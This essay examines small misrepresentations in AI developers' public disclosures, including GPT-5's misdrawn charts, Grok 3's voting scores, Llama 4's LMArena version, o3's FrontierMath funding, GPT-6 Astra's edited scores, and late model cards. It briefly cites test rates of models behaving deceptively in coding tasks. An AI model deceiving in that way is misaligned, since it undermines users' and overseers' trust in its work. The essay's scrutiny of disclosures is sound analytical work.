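# Small misrepresentations in AI developers' disclosures and their effect on credibility

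## What AI developers publish and what counts as a small misrepresentation

AI developers are the companies that train and release large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They publish their models' test scores, descriptions of what the models do badly, and promises about how they will handle dangerous abilities. Outsiders can check some of these statements but must take the others on trust. Readers have found a fair number of small faults in the statements they can check, such as charts whose bars did not match their labels and documents that were late or contradicted each other. Few of these faults would matter much alone, but they have attracted attention because the same companies make much larger claims about safety that nobody outside can verify, and the small faults raise the question of whether those claims are reliable.

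### Three documents and who can check them

Readers usually see the launch post first. This is the openly promotional blog post, livestream or press release that announces a model. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes prices, reports that the models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, and describes their coding, cybersecurity and safety. Marketing staff help produce such material. The Verge's *OpenAI gets caught vibe graphing* reports that a marketing employee was among those who apologised after OpenAI launched GPT-5 with misdrawn charts in August 2025.

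Most of the numbers in a launch post are scores on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare models. These scores are the easiest of a developer's statements to check, because anyone with access to the model can rerun a public benchmark, and some firms do so as a business. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* records one such outside run, with the effort setting in the title and a cost of $26.54 per task. According to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), however, most scores for the newest models come from the developers themselves, and independent results follow weeks to months after release. Outside results can later outnumber the developer's own. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) lists 213 reported results for GPT-5, of which only 27 came from OpenAI. But 202 of the 213 lacked at least one of two basic settings (the randomness of the model's output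 and the maximum length of its answers), so outsiders often cannot repeat the same test.

The system card, which some developers call a model card, is the longer technical document on a model's tests, limits and risks. Safety staff write it. David Robinson, for example, led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Outside groups run some of the tests in partnership with the developer. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 describes work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and by the UK's AI Security Institute. Readers can dispute the developer's conclusions from the other tests, but they cannot repeat those tests. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepted Anthropic's decision that the model fell short of the next biology threshold but disputed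 its decision on an autonomy threshold. He also complained that he could not tell what result would have crossed the biology threshold.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy, covering its models in general, on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts twelve developers with such a policy, under names like Responsible Scaling Policy, Preparedness Framework and Frontier Safety Framework. Each framework sets thresholds of ability, commits the developer to testing whether a model has crossed one, and states what happens if it has. Senior safety staff do at least some of the drafting. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* cites an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company's former head of preparedness had been closely involved in preparing its next framework, and that an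 internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, now handled all such governance.

Anyone can read a framework and compare its versions, and a changelog, a dated list of changes made after publication, makes this easier. It is much harder to find out whether the company does what the framework promises. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team, and the newspaper did not withdraw its report, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Nobody disputed that senior staff within existing teams were now in charge of areas such as biology and cybersecurity. But an outsider cannot tell from either the report or OpenAI's reply how much testing capacity the company had kept.

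### How one model gets several true scores

One model can have several accurate scores on the same benchmark, because a score also depends on the test settings: the reasoning effort, the number of attempts, the subset of questions, the grader, and the harness, which is the software around the model during a test (its tools, prompts, retries and memory). Suppose a developer tests a model called Alder on a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. The model, the benchmark and the results below are invented.

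| How the developer ran the test | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harness, normal effort, one attempt | 310 of 500 | 62% |
| Developer's own harness with a search tool, normal effort, one attempt | 350 of 500 | 70% |
| Own harness, maximum effort, one attempt | 365 of 500 | 73% |
| Same again, without 23 tasks that would not run on the developer's servers | 363 of 477 | 76% |
| Own harness, maximum effort, four attempts, any success counts | 410 of 500 | 82% |

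All five figures are true. Suppose a rival model scored 68% with the plain harness at normal effort. Alder trails it by six points on the same settings, but a launch chart that compares Alder's 76% with the rival's 68% shows Alder ahead by eight. A footnote may or may not mention the harness, the effort and the missing tasks. Alder's score may also come from a different checkpoint (a saved version of the model) than the one customers get.

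The invented spread is realistic. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro with a standardised harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own Claude Code. Six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% with the standardised harness, so changing the harness moved one model's score by about twice the gap between the lowest and highest of the six. The 23 missing tasks also have a precedent. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that, because of infrastructure trouble, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models.

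Other benchmarks are much less sensitive to the choice of harness. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks, and the harness explained 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model. (If about half of all runs succeed, the standard deviation is roughly 3 points between harnesses and 8 between models.) In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), the average effect of each harness was within 0.7 of a point, close to the difference between identical runs. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) helps reconcile these results by measuring how similarly different harnesses rank the same models. This measure ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another. Readers therefore cannot tell, without the settings, whether an undisclosed harness made little difference or determined the ranking.

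Test settings also affect safety results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that the effect of the harness varied from one benchmark to another. Developers want high scores on coding tests, but they often benefit from low scores on safety tests. For example, a low score on a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons lets the developer release it with fewer precautions. These scores depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability, and the score alone doesn't show whether that effort was half-hearted.

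### Four types of small misrepresentation

A small misrepresentation is a statement, figure or omission in a published disclosure that leaves a false impression but would not by itself change a decision about whether a model is safe to release. It can be accidental or deliberate, and even a true number can qualify by misleading readers. Hiding a dangerous test result is too serious to count, because it would be reason enough for distrust on its own.

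The most obvious type of small misrepresentation is a chart that does not match its numbers. In one GPT-5 chart, a rate of 50.0% had a shorter bar than a rate of 47.4%. Anyone who looks closely can catch this, and the correct figure is usually printed on the bar.

Misrepresentation is harder to spot when a developer chooses a score because it is flattering, or does not make clear the settings that produced it. The AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan gave an early account of how this happens in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, a July 2024 essay in the magazine Asterisk. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-4o reported a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. GPT-4o had written out its reasoning before answering, a practice known as chain of thought, but the models it was compared with had not. Under the same conditions as the other models, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. OpenAI's caption disclosed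 the method for GPT-4o but did not make clear that the other models had not used it. Anthropic had compared Claude 3 Opus with GPT-4 figures from March 2023, although OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo, which did better than Opus on more than half of the benchmarks with scores for both. Chan called Anthropic's mistake small because, in his own use, Opus did seem slightly better than any GPT-4 model.

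Another of Chan's examples is almost too serious to count as a small misrepresentation. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological attack, divided the job into five steps, and applied a statistical correction suited to five unrelated questions. This correction makes it harder for any result to count as significant, and OpenAI reported no significant effect. Chan argued that the five steps make up one task and that the combined result did show a significant benefit for people with some expertise. Such corrections are routine, so the choice was not outlandish, but it bore directly on how dangerous the model was.

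Documents can also mislead by being missing, late or inconsistent. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Of these, 498 had a model card and 376 had safety-specific fields, but the safety sections often gave only a general warning and described no tests. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 model cards and found that technical categories appeared in over 90% of them, while safety-critical ones often appeared in fewer than half. A gap becomes a misrepresentation when the developer has promised the document, or when silence lets readers assume that tests took place and went well.

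The last type is a claim that the developer later withdraws, either a result that did not hold up or a promise that it dropped. Withdrawing a claim can be honest, even admirable. Readers are misled before the withdrawal, or afterward if the developer changes the text without telling anyone.

### Error, selection and lying

A misrepresentation can be an honest error, favourable selection or a lie. In an honest error, the developer believes a false statement. In favourable selection, each statement is true, but the developer has chosen the flattering ones. A lie is a statement that the speaker knows is false and wants others to believe. Chan thought that outright fraud was rare and that specific claims about benchmark scores were "almost always correct". He warned that exaggeration need not be deliberate, because it is difficult to know how well a model performs. Selection can also be unintentional.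 If staff recheck only the disappointing scores, the published scores will be biased upwards even if everyone acts in good faith.

Outsiders can seldom tell which of these occurred, because they differ in what people inside the company knew and intended, and the published page looks the same in every case. The GPT-5 charts, for example, are consistent with two different explanations. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attributed them to staff who "were working late and were very tired". PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* suggests, perhaps half in jest, that GPT-5 itself made them.

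Many statements together give better evidence of a motive than one does, because unmotivated mistakes should hurt the developer about as often as they help it. Zhu applied a version of this test to revisions of safety frameworks, using two explanations from the study of organisations. If specialised staff do not see everything their colleagues change, the changelog should omit favourable and unfavourable changes about equally often. If an organisation presents one thing and does another, it should omit unfavourable changes more often. Developers failed to announce clearly 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one, which leans towards the second explanation. However, Zhu coded the changes with a language model's help and no second human coder, and a difference of this size could come from concealment or from the ordinary wish to lead with good news.

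### From charts to promises

Safety commitments rest largely on the developer's word. Readers cannot see whether testers worked hard at elicitation, whether they tested the checkpoint that the company released, or whether managers would hold back a profitable model that crossed a threshold. But they can check how the company handles its charts, scores and documents. Carelessness or bias there is in principle evidence about the claims readers can't check, to the extent that developers who are careless or biased about safety show these faults more often than careful ones.

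One reply is that launch charts are marketing and provide little evidence about safety work. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 rollout proves product marketing still matters* analyzes the GPT-5 episode as a failure of product marketing. This reply has considerable merit. Marketers and safety researchers are mostly different people with different training, and a company could be sloppy with its slides but careful in its testing. Outsiders who have rerun the tests behind the charts also tend to get similar numbers. Epoch AI found that developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, matched those from independent runs.

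However, the chart-making and the safety work are not fully separate. The misplaced 50.0% bar was in a chart of how often models behaved deceptively in tests, which is a safety measure. Both kinds of work also follow the same launch schedule. Altman blamed late hours for the charts, and Robinson, who had led the safety reports, wrote after leaving that OpenAI's sprint from launch to launch left too little room for care. If haste causes both kinds of error, a botched chart is a weak sign of trouble in the safety work, even when the people who drew it had no part in the tests. It is reasonable to suspect that haste causes both, but Robinson is one witness, OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, and nobody outside the company has been able to confirm the link.

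## Case reports: launch charts and benchmark scores

The GPT-5 charts are the best-known launch-day error and the easiest to analyse, because OpenAI later published corrected versions. In most of the other cases, the bars matched their labels, but critics objected to how the developer had obtained the numbers or what it had compared them with.

### GPT-5: bars that did not match their labels

In its August 2025 livestream introducing GPT-5, OpenAI showed a chart of scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. GPT-5 scored 74.9%, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3 scored 69.1%, and the older GPT-4o scored 30.8%. FlowingData, a site about data visualisation, pointed out that the bars for o3 and GPT-4o were equally tall, and that the bar for GPT-5 without extended reasoning (52.8%) was taller than o3's. A later chart gave "coding deception" rates of 50.0% for GPT-5 and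 47.4% for o3, but PC Gamer estimated that o3's bar was roughly three times as tall as GPT-5's.

The statistician Edward Tufte proposed a measure of this kind of distortion in 1983. His "lie factor" is the percentage change shown in a graphic divided by the percentage change in the data. A faithful chart has a lie factor of 1, and Tufte considered anything above 1.05 or below 0.95 a substantial distortion. Suppose two models score 60% and 66%, and the axis of a bar chart comparing them starts at 50%. The bars are then 10 and 16 units tall, so a 10% improvement looks like a 60% improvement and the lie factor is 6.

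On the deception chart, GPT-5's 50.0% is 5.5% higher than o3's 47.4%, but its bar is less than half as tall. If the bar were exactly half as tall, the lie factor would be −50 / 5.5, or about −9. If it was a third as tall, the factor is about −12. The minus sign means the bar changed in the wrong direction as well as by the wrong amount.

The coding chart improved GPT-5's image more. GPT-5's score was only 8.4% higher than o3's, but o3's bar was no taller than GPT-4o's. If OpenAI drew the other bars to scale, GPT-5 appeared to beat o3 by about 143%, which is a lie factor of 17.

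Calculating the lie factor assumes that the printed numbers are correct, but one number on the deception chart was wrong. OpenAI's revised chart put GPT-5's rate at 16.5%, which is 35% of o3's 47.4% and is consistent with the height of the bar in the livestream. OpenAI had apparently drawn that bar correctly but mislabelled it, whereas the error on the coding chart was in the bars. According to Tech.co, Sam Altman likewise said on Reddit that the numbers on one slide were accurate, but "on another slide we screwed up numbers."

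These details suggest an honest mistake. The bar was already short in the livestream, so somebody had presumably plotted it from a figure near 16.5% before anyone complained. The wrong label also made GPT-5 look three times as deceptive as OpenAI had measured it to be, which no company would do on purpose. Tech.co said the graphs made the model look better at avoiding deception than it was, but that would be true only if the mistaken 50.0% were correct. The coding chart did flatter GPT-5, but one error that helped OpenAI and one that hurt it is roughly what you would expect from tired staff. Altman blamed late hours, said that much of a livestream comes together at the last moment, and denied that an AI had made the charts. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm any of this, and the 16.5% comes from OpenAI's own test.

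OpenAI corrected the charts in its blog post, although PC Gamer found the original video still on YouTube with the errors. OpenAI also added a disclaimer to the corrected coding chart that it had used only 477 of the 500 tasks. Some observers suspected the company of dropping the other 23 to beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which had scored 74.5%.

OpenAI disclosed the omission, but there is little support for the suspicion about its purpose. OpenAI had left out the same number of tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini that spring, before Opus 4.1 existed, and Epoch AI attributed that gap to infrastructure problems. The omission could still have decided the ranking. A score of 74.9% on 477 tasks means GPT-5 solved about 357. To stay ahead of 74.5% on all 500, it would have had to solve 16 of the missing 23, and at its usual rate it would have solved 17. If it had failed all 23, its score would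 have been about 71%. A lead of 0.4 points was too small to mean much with or without the missing tasks.

### Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5: a disputed table and a replaced chart

PC Gamer had wondered whether OpenAI's own model made the GPT-5 charts. Anthropic faced a similar suspicion in July 2026, when critics on social media objected to the highlighting in Claude Opus 5's benchmark table and to the axis of a chart. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, thought Anthropic's staff had trusted Claude too much. Someone replied in the same thread that people make the charts by hand.

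The cause matters because if staff were publishing Claude's work without checking it, the same habit could affect system cards and other safety documents, whereas a slip made by hand would have few implications beyond the chart. But remarks in a thread are weak evidence, and the cause remains unsettled. The launch post, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, had no correction or changelog on 26 July. This is the weakest case here, and equating it with the GPT-5 charts would be unfair to Anthropic.

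Whether a shortened axis misleads depends on the type of chart. Readers judge a bar by its length, so a bar chart that starts above zero exaggerates differences. Many of Anthropic's comparisons for Opus 5 plot score against cost at different effort settings. Readers judge these curves by the position of their points, so a shortened axis can be a reasonable way to make small differences visible.

Anthropic had handled an earlier error more openly. On 30 June 2026, the day it launched Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic replaced a chart of cost against performance on BrowseComp, a test of how well models find information on the web. It explained the change in a dated changelog at the foot of the launch post. The first chart used a simpler method than the company's standard one and understated the new model's performance. The replacement used the system card's method, in which the model could use up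 to 10 million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write), condense its earlier work, and call tools from within code. Anthropic sent the correction to The Decoder (2026), which then noted that Sonnet 5 was roughly level with the larger Opus 4.8 in the new chart.

In *Anthropic Changed the Sonnet 5 Chart After It Made Sonnet Look Bad*, the software developer Vincent Schmalbach observed that the cost axis ended at about $10 in the old chart and $50 in the new one. He added that the old chart was gone, so readers had to compare screenshots. He accepted that the new method might be better, but wanted Anthropic to keep both charts and their data public.

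Schmalbach is right about the missing chart, but his charge that Anthropic tampered with evidence goes too far. Anthropic announced the edit, stated the direction of the error, and pointed to a method that readers could look up. A single correction can't show whether Anthropic would have spotted a mistake in its favor as quickly.

### Grok 3: sixty-four answers against one

In February 2025, xAI published a chart in which two Grok 3 reasoning models beat o3-mini-high, then OpenAI's best publicly available reasoning model, on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students. OpenAI employees pointed out that xAI had used cons@64 (consensus at 64) only for its own models. Under this method, a model answers each question 64 times and its most frequent answer counts. On first attempts alone, both Grok models scored below o3-mini-high.

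Voting helps on questions that a model often gets wrong, provided that it gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. An AIME paper has 15 questions. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model always solves nine of them, never solves one, and solves each of the other five on 45% of its attempts, with its mistakes scattered over many different answers. A single attempt then scores an average of 11.25 out of 15 (9 + 5 × 0.45), or 75%. Over 64 attempts, the right answer to each of the five harder questions turns up about 29 times, far more often than any wrong answer, so voting gets all five right and raises the score to 14 out of 15, or 93%. The model is the same, but the second score takes about 64 times as much computation.

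Voting does not always help. If the model gives the right answer on 20% of attempts and the same wrong answer on 35%, a single attempt sometimes succeeds but the vote almost always fails. A developer that reports the voting score therefore reports a real property of the model, which is that its errors are less consistent than its correct answers. But someone who asks the model a question only once does not get that performance.

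Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts. OpenAI had indeed shown voting scores for some models and not others, but in comparisons among its own models. xAI used the method to rank itself above a competitor while advertising Grok 3 as the world's smartest AI. Another participant in the argument redrew the chart with voting scores for nearly every model. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert said the new chart still left out how much computing each score had required.

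Neither side disputed the individual numbers, but they disagreed over whether a company may compare its best score under any conditions with a rival's ordinary score. Such a comparison is hard to defend in a chart meant to rank models. xAI could have avoided the problem by printing first-attempt scores for every model.

### Llama 4 and o3: models that the public did not get

Grok 3 customers could in principle reproduce the higher score by asking each question 64 times. Meta and OpenAI, however, each published results from a model version that the public could not use.

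Meta's case involved LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a rating that placed its Maverick model second on the site. An experimental version tuned for conversation had earned that rating. Meta's launch material mentioned this, but not prominently, and the version released for download was different. Researchers soon noticed that the LMArena version wrote longer answers, full of emojis. LMArena revised its rules to prevent a repeat and said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. The downloadable Maverick ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

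Meta denied manipulating its results, but accounts of the denial differ. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at the company, rejected a rumour that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the benchmark questions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, describes a broader denial that also covered the charge that Meta had used an internal version to boost its scores. Training on the questions would be much graver, because a model that has seen them may score highly with little ability, whereas the experimental Maverick did please voters.

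In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, admitted to the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit," according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, which supports the complaint about versions but not the rumour about training.

LeCun's account is credible in that he was among Meta's most senior scientists and it fits what LMArena had already found. But he said he had had almost no involvement with the company's language models since the first Llama, and he was leaving on bad terms to start a firm built on a rival approach. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had been "really upset" and had sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. If so, the people who published the scores had misled Zuckerberg as well as the public,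 and it would be wrong to treat Meta as having had a single intention.

The case of OpenAI's o3 is more complicated, because it involved both an unavailable version of the model and an undisclosed relationship. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of new and unpublished mathematics problems curated by Epoch AI. Earlier models had scored less than 2%. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10%.

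Several things had changed between the two tests. In December, OpenAI had used very large amounts of computing for each answer, which one of its researchers mentioned during the announcement. Epoch AI used a newer and larger set of problems, and suggested that OpenAI might also have had a more powerful harness. The released o3 was also a different model from the December one, because OpenAI had tuned it for speed and everyday use. OpenAI's December results had included a lower figure that roughly matched Epoch AI's. So the 25% was probably a true score for a system that nobody could buy. OpenAI's fault was to let people go on thinking the score was o3's, and to release a weaker model under the same name without drawing attention to the difference. The score held up well as a forecast, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% on the benchmark's hardest tier less than two years later.

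OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath is harder to excuse. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reports that OpenAI had paid to develop the benchmark and had apparently instructed Epoch AI to tell nobody until the day of the o3 announcement. The arrangement became widely known after an Epoch AI contractor complained online that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not been told about it. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. He acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI had kept back a hold-out set, which OpenAI had not seen, to verify results independently. OpenAI had also agreed not to train on the material, but only verbally.

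Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the field, called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" and said that OpenAI had designed it to exaggerate its progress towards human-level AI. The first charge is easier to support than the second. There is no evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and access to them would not by itself raise a score. Meyer asked OpenAI whether it had used its access in training, but it had not answered by the time he published. But much of FrontierMath's value lay in its secrecy and apparent independence, and people who heard the announcement did not know that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and held most of the answers. They would have wanted to know this even if every number was correct. This is also the only omission among these episodes that a contract imposed, so tiredness and haste cannot explain it.

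### GPT-6 Astra: scores that changed after publication

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and kept changing the scores in its launch post afterwards. Emily Forlini, a reporter at Fortune, found the changes by comparing snapshots of the page in an internet archive. The table shows her figures beside those in the post, *GPT-6 Astra*, as of 5 September. GPT-5.6 Sol is Astra's predecessor, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 are Anthropic's models.

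| Test and model | First version | Edited version | 5 September | Whom the first edit helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | Astra |
| Hallucination rate, Sol (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | Sol |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% | Astra |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | Astra |
| Exploits for recent software flaws, Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% | Sol |
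| Coding, Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% | Astra |
| HealthBench Professional, Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% | Anthropic |
| HealthBench Professional, Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% | Anthropic |

Some of these figures changed more than twice. On the evening of 4 September, Forlini recorded 83% for Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath, and by the next day the figure was back at 87.8%. The Japanese version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave 90.2% for the older Fable 5 on the same test, while the English version gave 87.8%.

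TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* seems to overstate the case when it concludes that the pattern "runs mostly one way". The first edits made Astra look better by comparison on three of the five tests and narrowed its lead on the other two, which is about the split chance would produce. OpenAI also reversed the largest edits in Astra's favour within two days, including the ten-point cut to Fable 5.1's mathematics score. By 5 September, the remaining differences from the first version were a gain of 0.2 points for Astra in coding and, on HealthBench, gains of 1.5 points for Fable 5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 5. According to a footnote, OpenAI had run HealthBench on the Claude models itself, so the figures that helped its competitor were its own.

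The reversals don't undo all the harm, because the post contained the flattering figures when it first became widely visible, and many people read a launch post only once, on launch day.

OpenAI told Forlini that most test results vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, the harness and the run, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimates. This is plausible for the mathematics scores, which fit a test of about 41 problems worth 2.4 points each. Fable 5.1's ten-point fall would then amount to only four problems. But if a few points are noise, there was no good reason to replace 57.7% with 57.9%. Noise also does not explain how the company chose which result to print.

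Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers whom Forlini consulted, suspected some "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions to raise the scores. They also complained that Astra's system card did not give the number of items in the hallucination test. Without that number, readers cannot judge how much the fall from 4.2% to 2% matters, since it would mean 22 fewer errors in a test of 1,000 items but only about two in a test of 100. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was less suspicious. He said that checkpoints, harnesses and graders are typically still changing in the last days before a launch, though he wanted companies to explain revised scores.

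OpenAI explained one of the revisions. Its test of recent software flaws limited each attempt to 300 turns, and OpenAI wrote in a footnote that Sol's 5.5% resulted from this limit, which real customers would not face. Sol had scored 11.5% with fewer such interruptions. The company also told Forlini that it preferred the lower figure because the higher one came from a reasoning level it did not sell for Sol. The choice is convenient, since Astra's 39.0% is about seven times 5.5% but only about three and a half times 11.5%, though readers of the footnote can make both comparisons. The text of the post on 5 September had no changelog for the other revisions, although Anthropic had provided one for Sonnet 5 two months earlier.

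OpenAI's explanation for the post's disappearance was worse than any of the score changes. The company published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time and then took it down, and readers who followed links to it more than an hour later got error messages. Altman wrote that OpenAI had "hit a little snag" in getting the post up. The company first told Fortune that a bug in its publishing software was the cause, then blamed an internet outage. Eventually it said it had withdrawn the post for a reason that it could not disclose and that was unrelated to the benchmark figures.

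A press officer may have passed on bad information, and a company can have legitimate reasons to withdraw a post and keep quiet about it. But if the last account is true, the first two were false or badly incomplete, and somebody at OpenAI knew that when the company gave them. Test noise cannot account for three different explanations of one decision. The subject was trivial, but this is the clearest example here of a developer giving inconsistent accounts of its own conduct.

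### Two harnesses in one row

Astra's most widely quoted score was 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals players must work out for themselves. The score depends on how few actions they need compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested Astra with two harnesses. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of $26,098, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features, at $18,817.

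The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. The choice of harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% at the lowest effort setting, 34 points above its best result in the standard harness.

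OpenAI had argued for such a harness before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, explained that the standard harness discarded a model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the history once it exceeded 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out each game afresh on every move. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and condensed histories, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product Codex use both settings, so OpenAI considered the higher score a better guide to what customers would get.

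ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that it treats every developer's models alike and that a truly general intelligence should cope with it. Both positions are reasonable because people use the scores for different purposes. A customer choosing a product wants to know how a model performs with its normal memory, while someone comparing models from different companies wants each tested under the same conditions.

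OpenAI's launch table served neither reader well. It put Astra's 99.9%, from OpenAI's harness, in the same row as 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, both from the standard harness. A footnote disclosed which harness Astra had used, but not that the other two had used a different one. Chan found the same fault in OpenAI's GPT-4o post in 2024. With the standard harness for all three, Astra led Opus 5 by 32.5 points instead of 69.7, and Sol by 55 instead of 92. Opus 5 also does far better with help, and TNW reports that it cleared every level with a harness built by the chipmaker Nvidia.

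Astra was also well ahead under equal conditions, so the table exaggerated a real advance. OpenAI did not hide the standard result, which ARC Prize published on launch day. But OpenAI knew the baseline was flawed. Five weeks earlier, it had told readers that Sol's 7.8% came from a harness that severely impaired the model's memory, and it still used that figure as the baseline for Astra.

A smaller revision to the same score shows how selection can inflate a result without any bad faith. OpenAI's pre-launch draft for journalists gave Astra 98.6%, and the published post gave 99.9%. In ARC Prize's results, 98.6% is the adapter score at maximum effort and 99.9% is the score at a lower setting called high. OpenAI had probably just switched to the best of the six effort levels, in line with the post's note that scores are "the maximum at any effort". The six adapter scores spanned about three points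 and did not rise steadily with effort, which suggests that some of the variation was luck. The highest of several such scores will usually overstate what the model would score on a rerun.

The mixed row misled journalists. TNW admitted that its launch coverage had compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harness, and that its follow-up article had, on the same basis, described Astra as matching humans.

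## Case reports: system cards that were missing, late or inconsistent

Readers could find the faults in launch charts because the charts were public, but they cannot check a system card that was never published. In spring 2025, Google released a model about three weeks before publishing its card, and OpenAI released one without a card. Later disputes were mostly about published cards that were inconsistent with what the same company had written elsewhere.

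### Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1: models without cards

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. It said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* pointed out that the announcement did not contain the word "safety".

Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, compared the model's release with three promises Google had made. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the state of the art, and to include the safety tests it had run. That October it accepted a voluntary G7 code with a similar duty to report capabilities and limitations. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 it promised to be open about its safety testing, except where this would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive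 commercial information, and to explain what part governments and other outsiders played in assessing risk.

Google told the two reporters on 2 April that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a card was "forthcoming". It did not answer when they asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. The six-page card came out on 16 April. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, report that the company called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate".

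Google's best defence is that the model was still a preview. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a detailed technical report once per model family, after the 2.5 series became generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities. A longer report followed in late June. But the White House promise covered "major public model releases", and Google was offering this preview through its own public products and to American college students. The White House promise also applied to models that were ahead of the field, and Google had just cited benchmarks to advertise that this one was.

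Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suggested that the delay meant either that Google had not finished its safety tests or that it had a new policy of withholding the results until full release. Late publication left readers uninformed for three weeks, but unfinished tests would have meant that the public was using a model whose dangers Google had not yet measured. Google said it had tested the model before making it available, and no public evidence contradicts this.

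Criticism continued after the delay ended. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the activist group PauseAI, that called the episode "a troubling breach of trust". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that its outside testers, for Gemini 2.5 and other models, included the UK's AI Security Institute. Google had declined to give this information about the institute in April, and its reply did not say whether the institute had tested the model before launch. The lawmakers also asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public gets access, which would rule out the preview defence.

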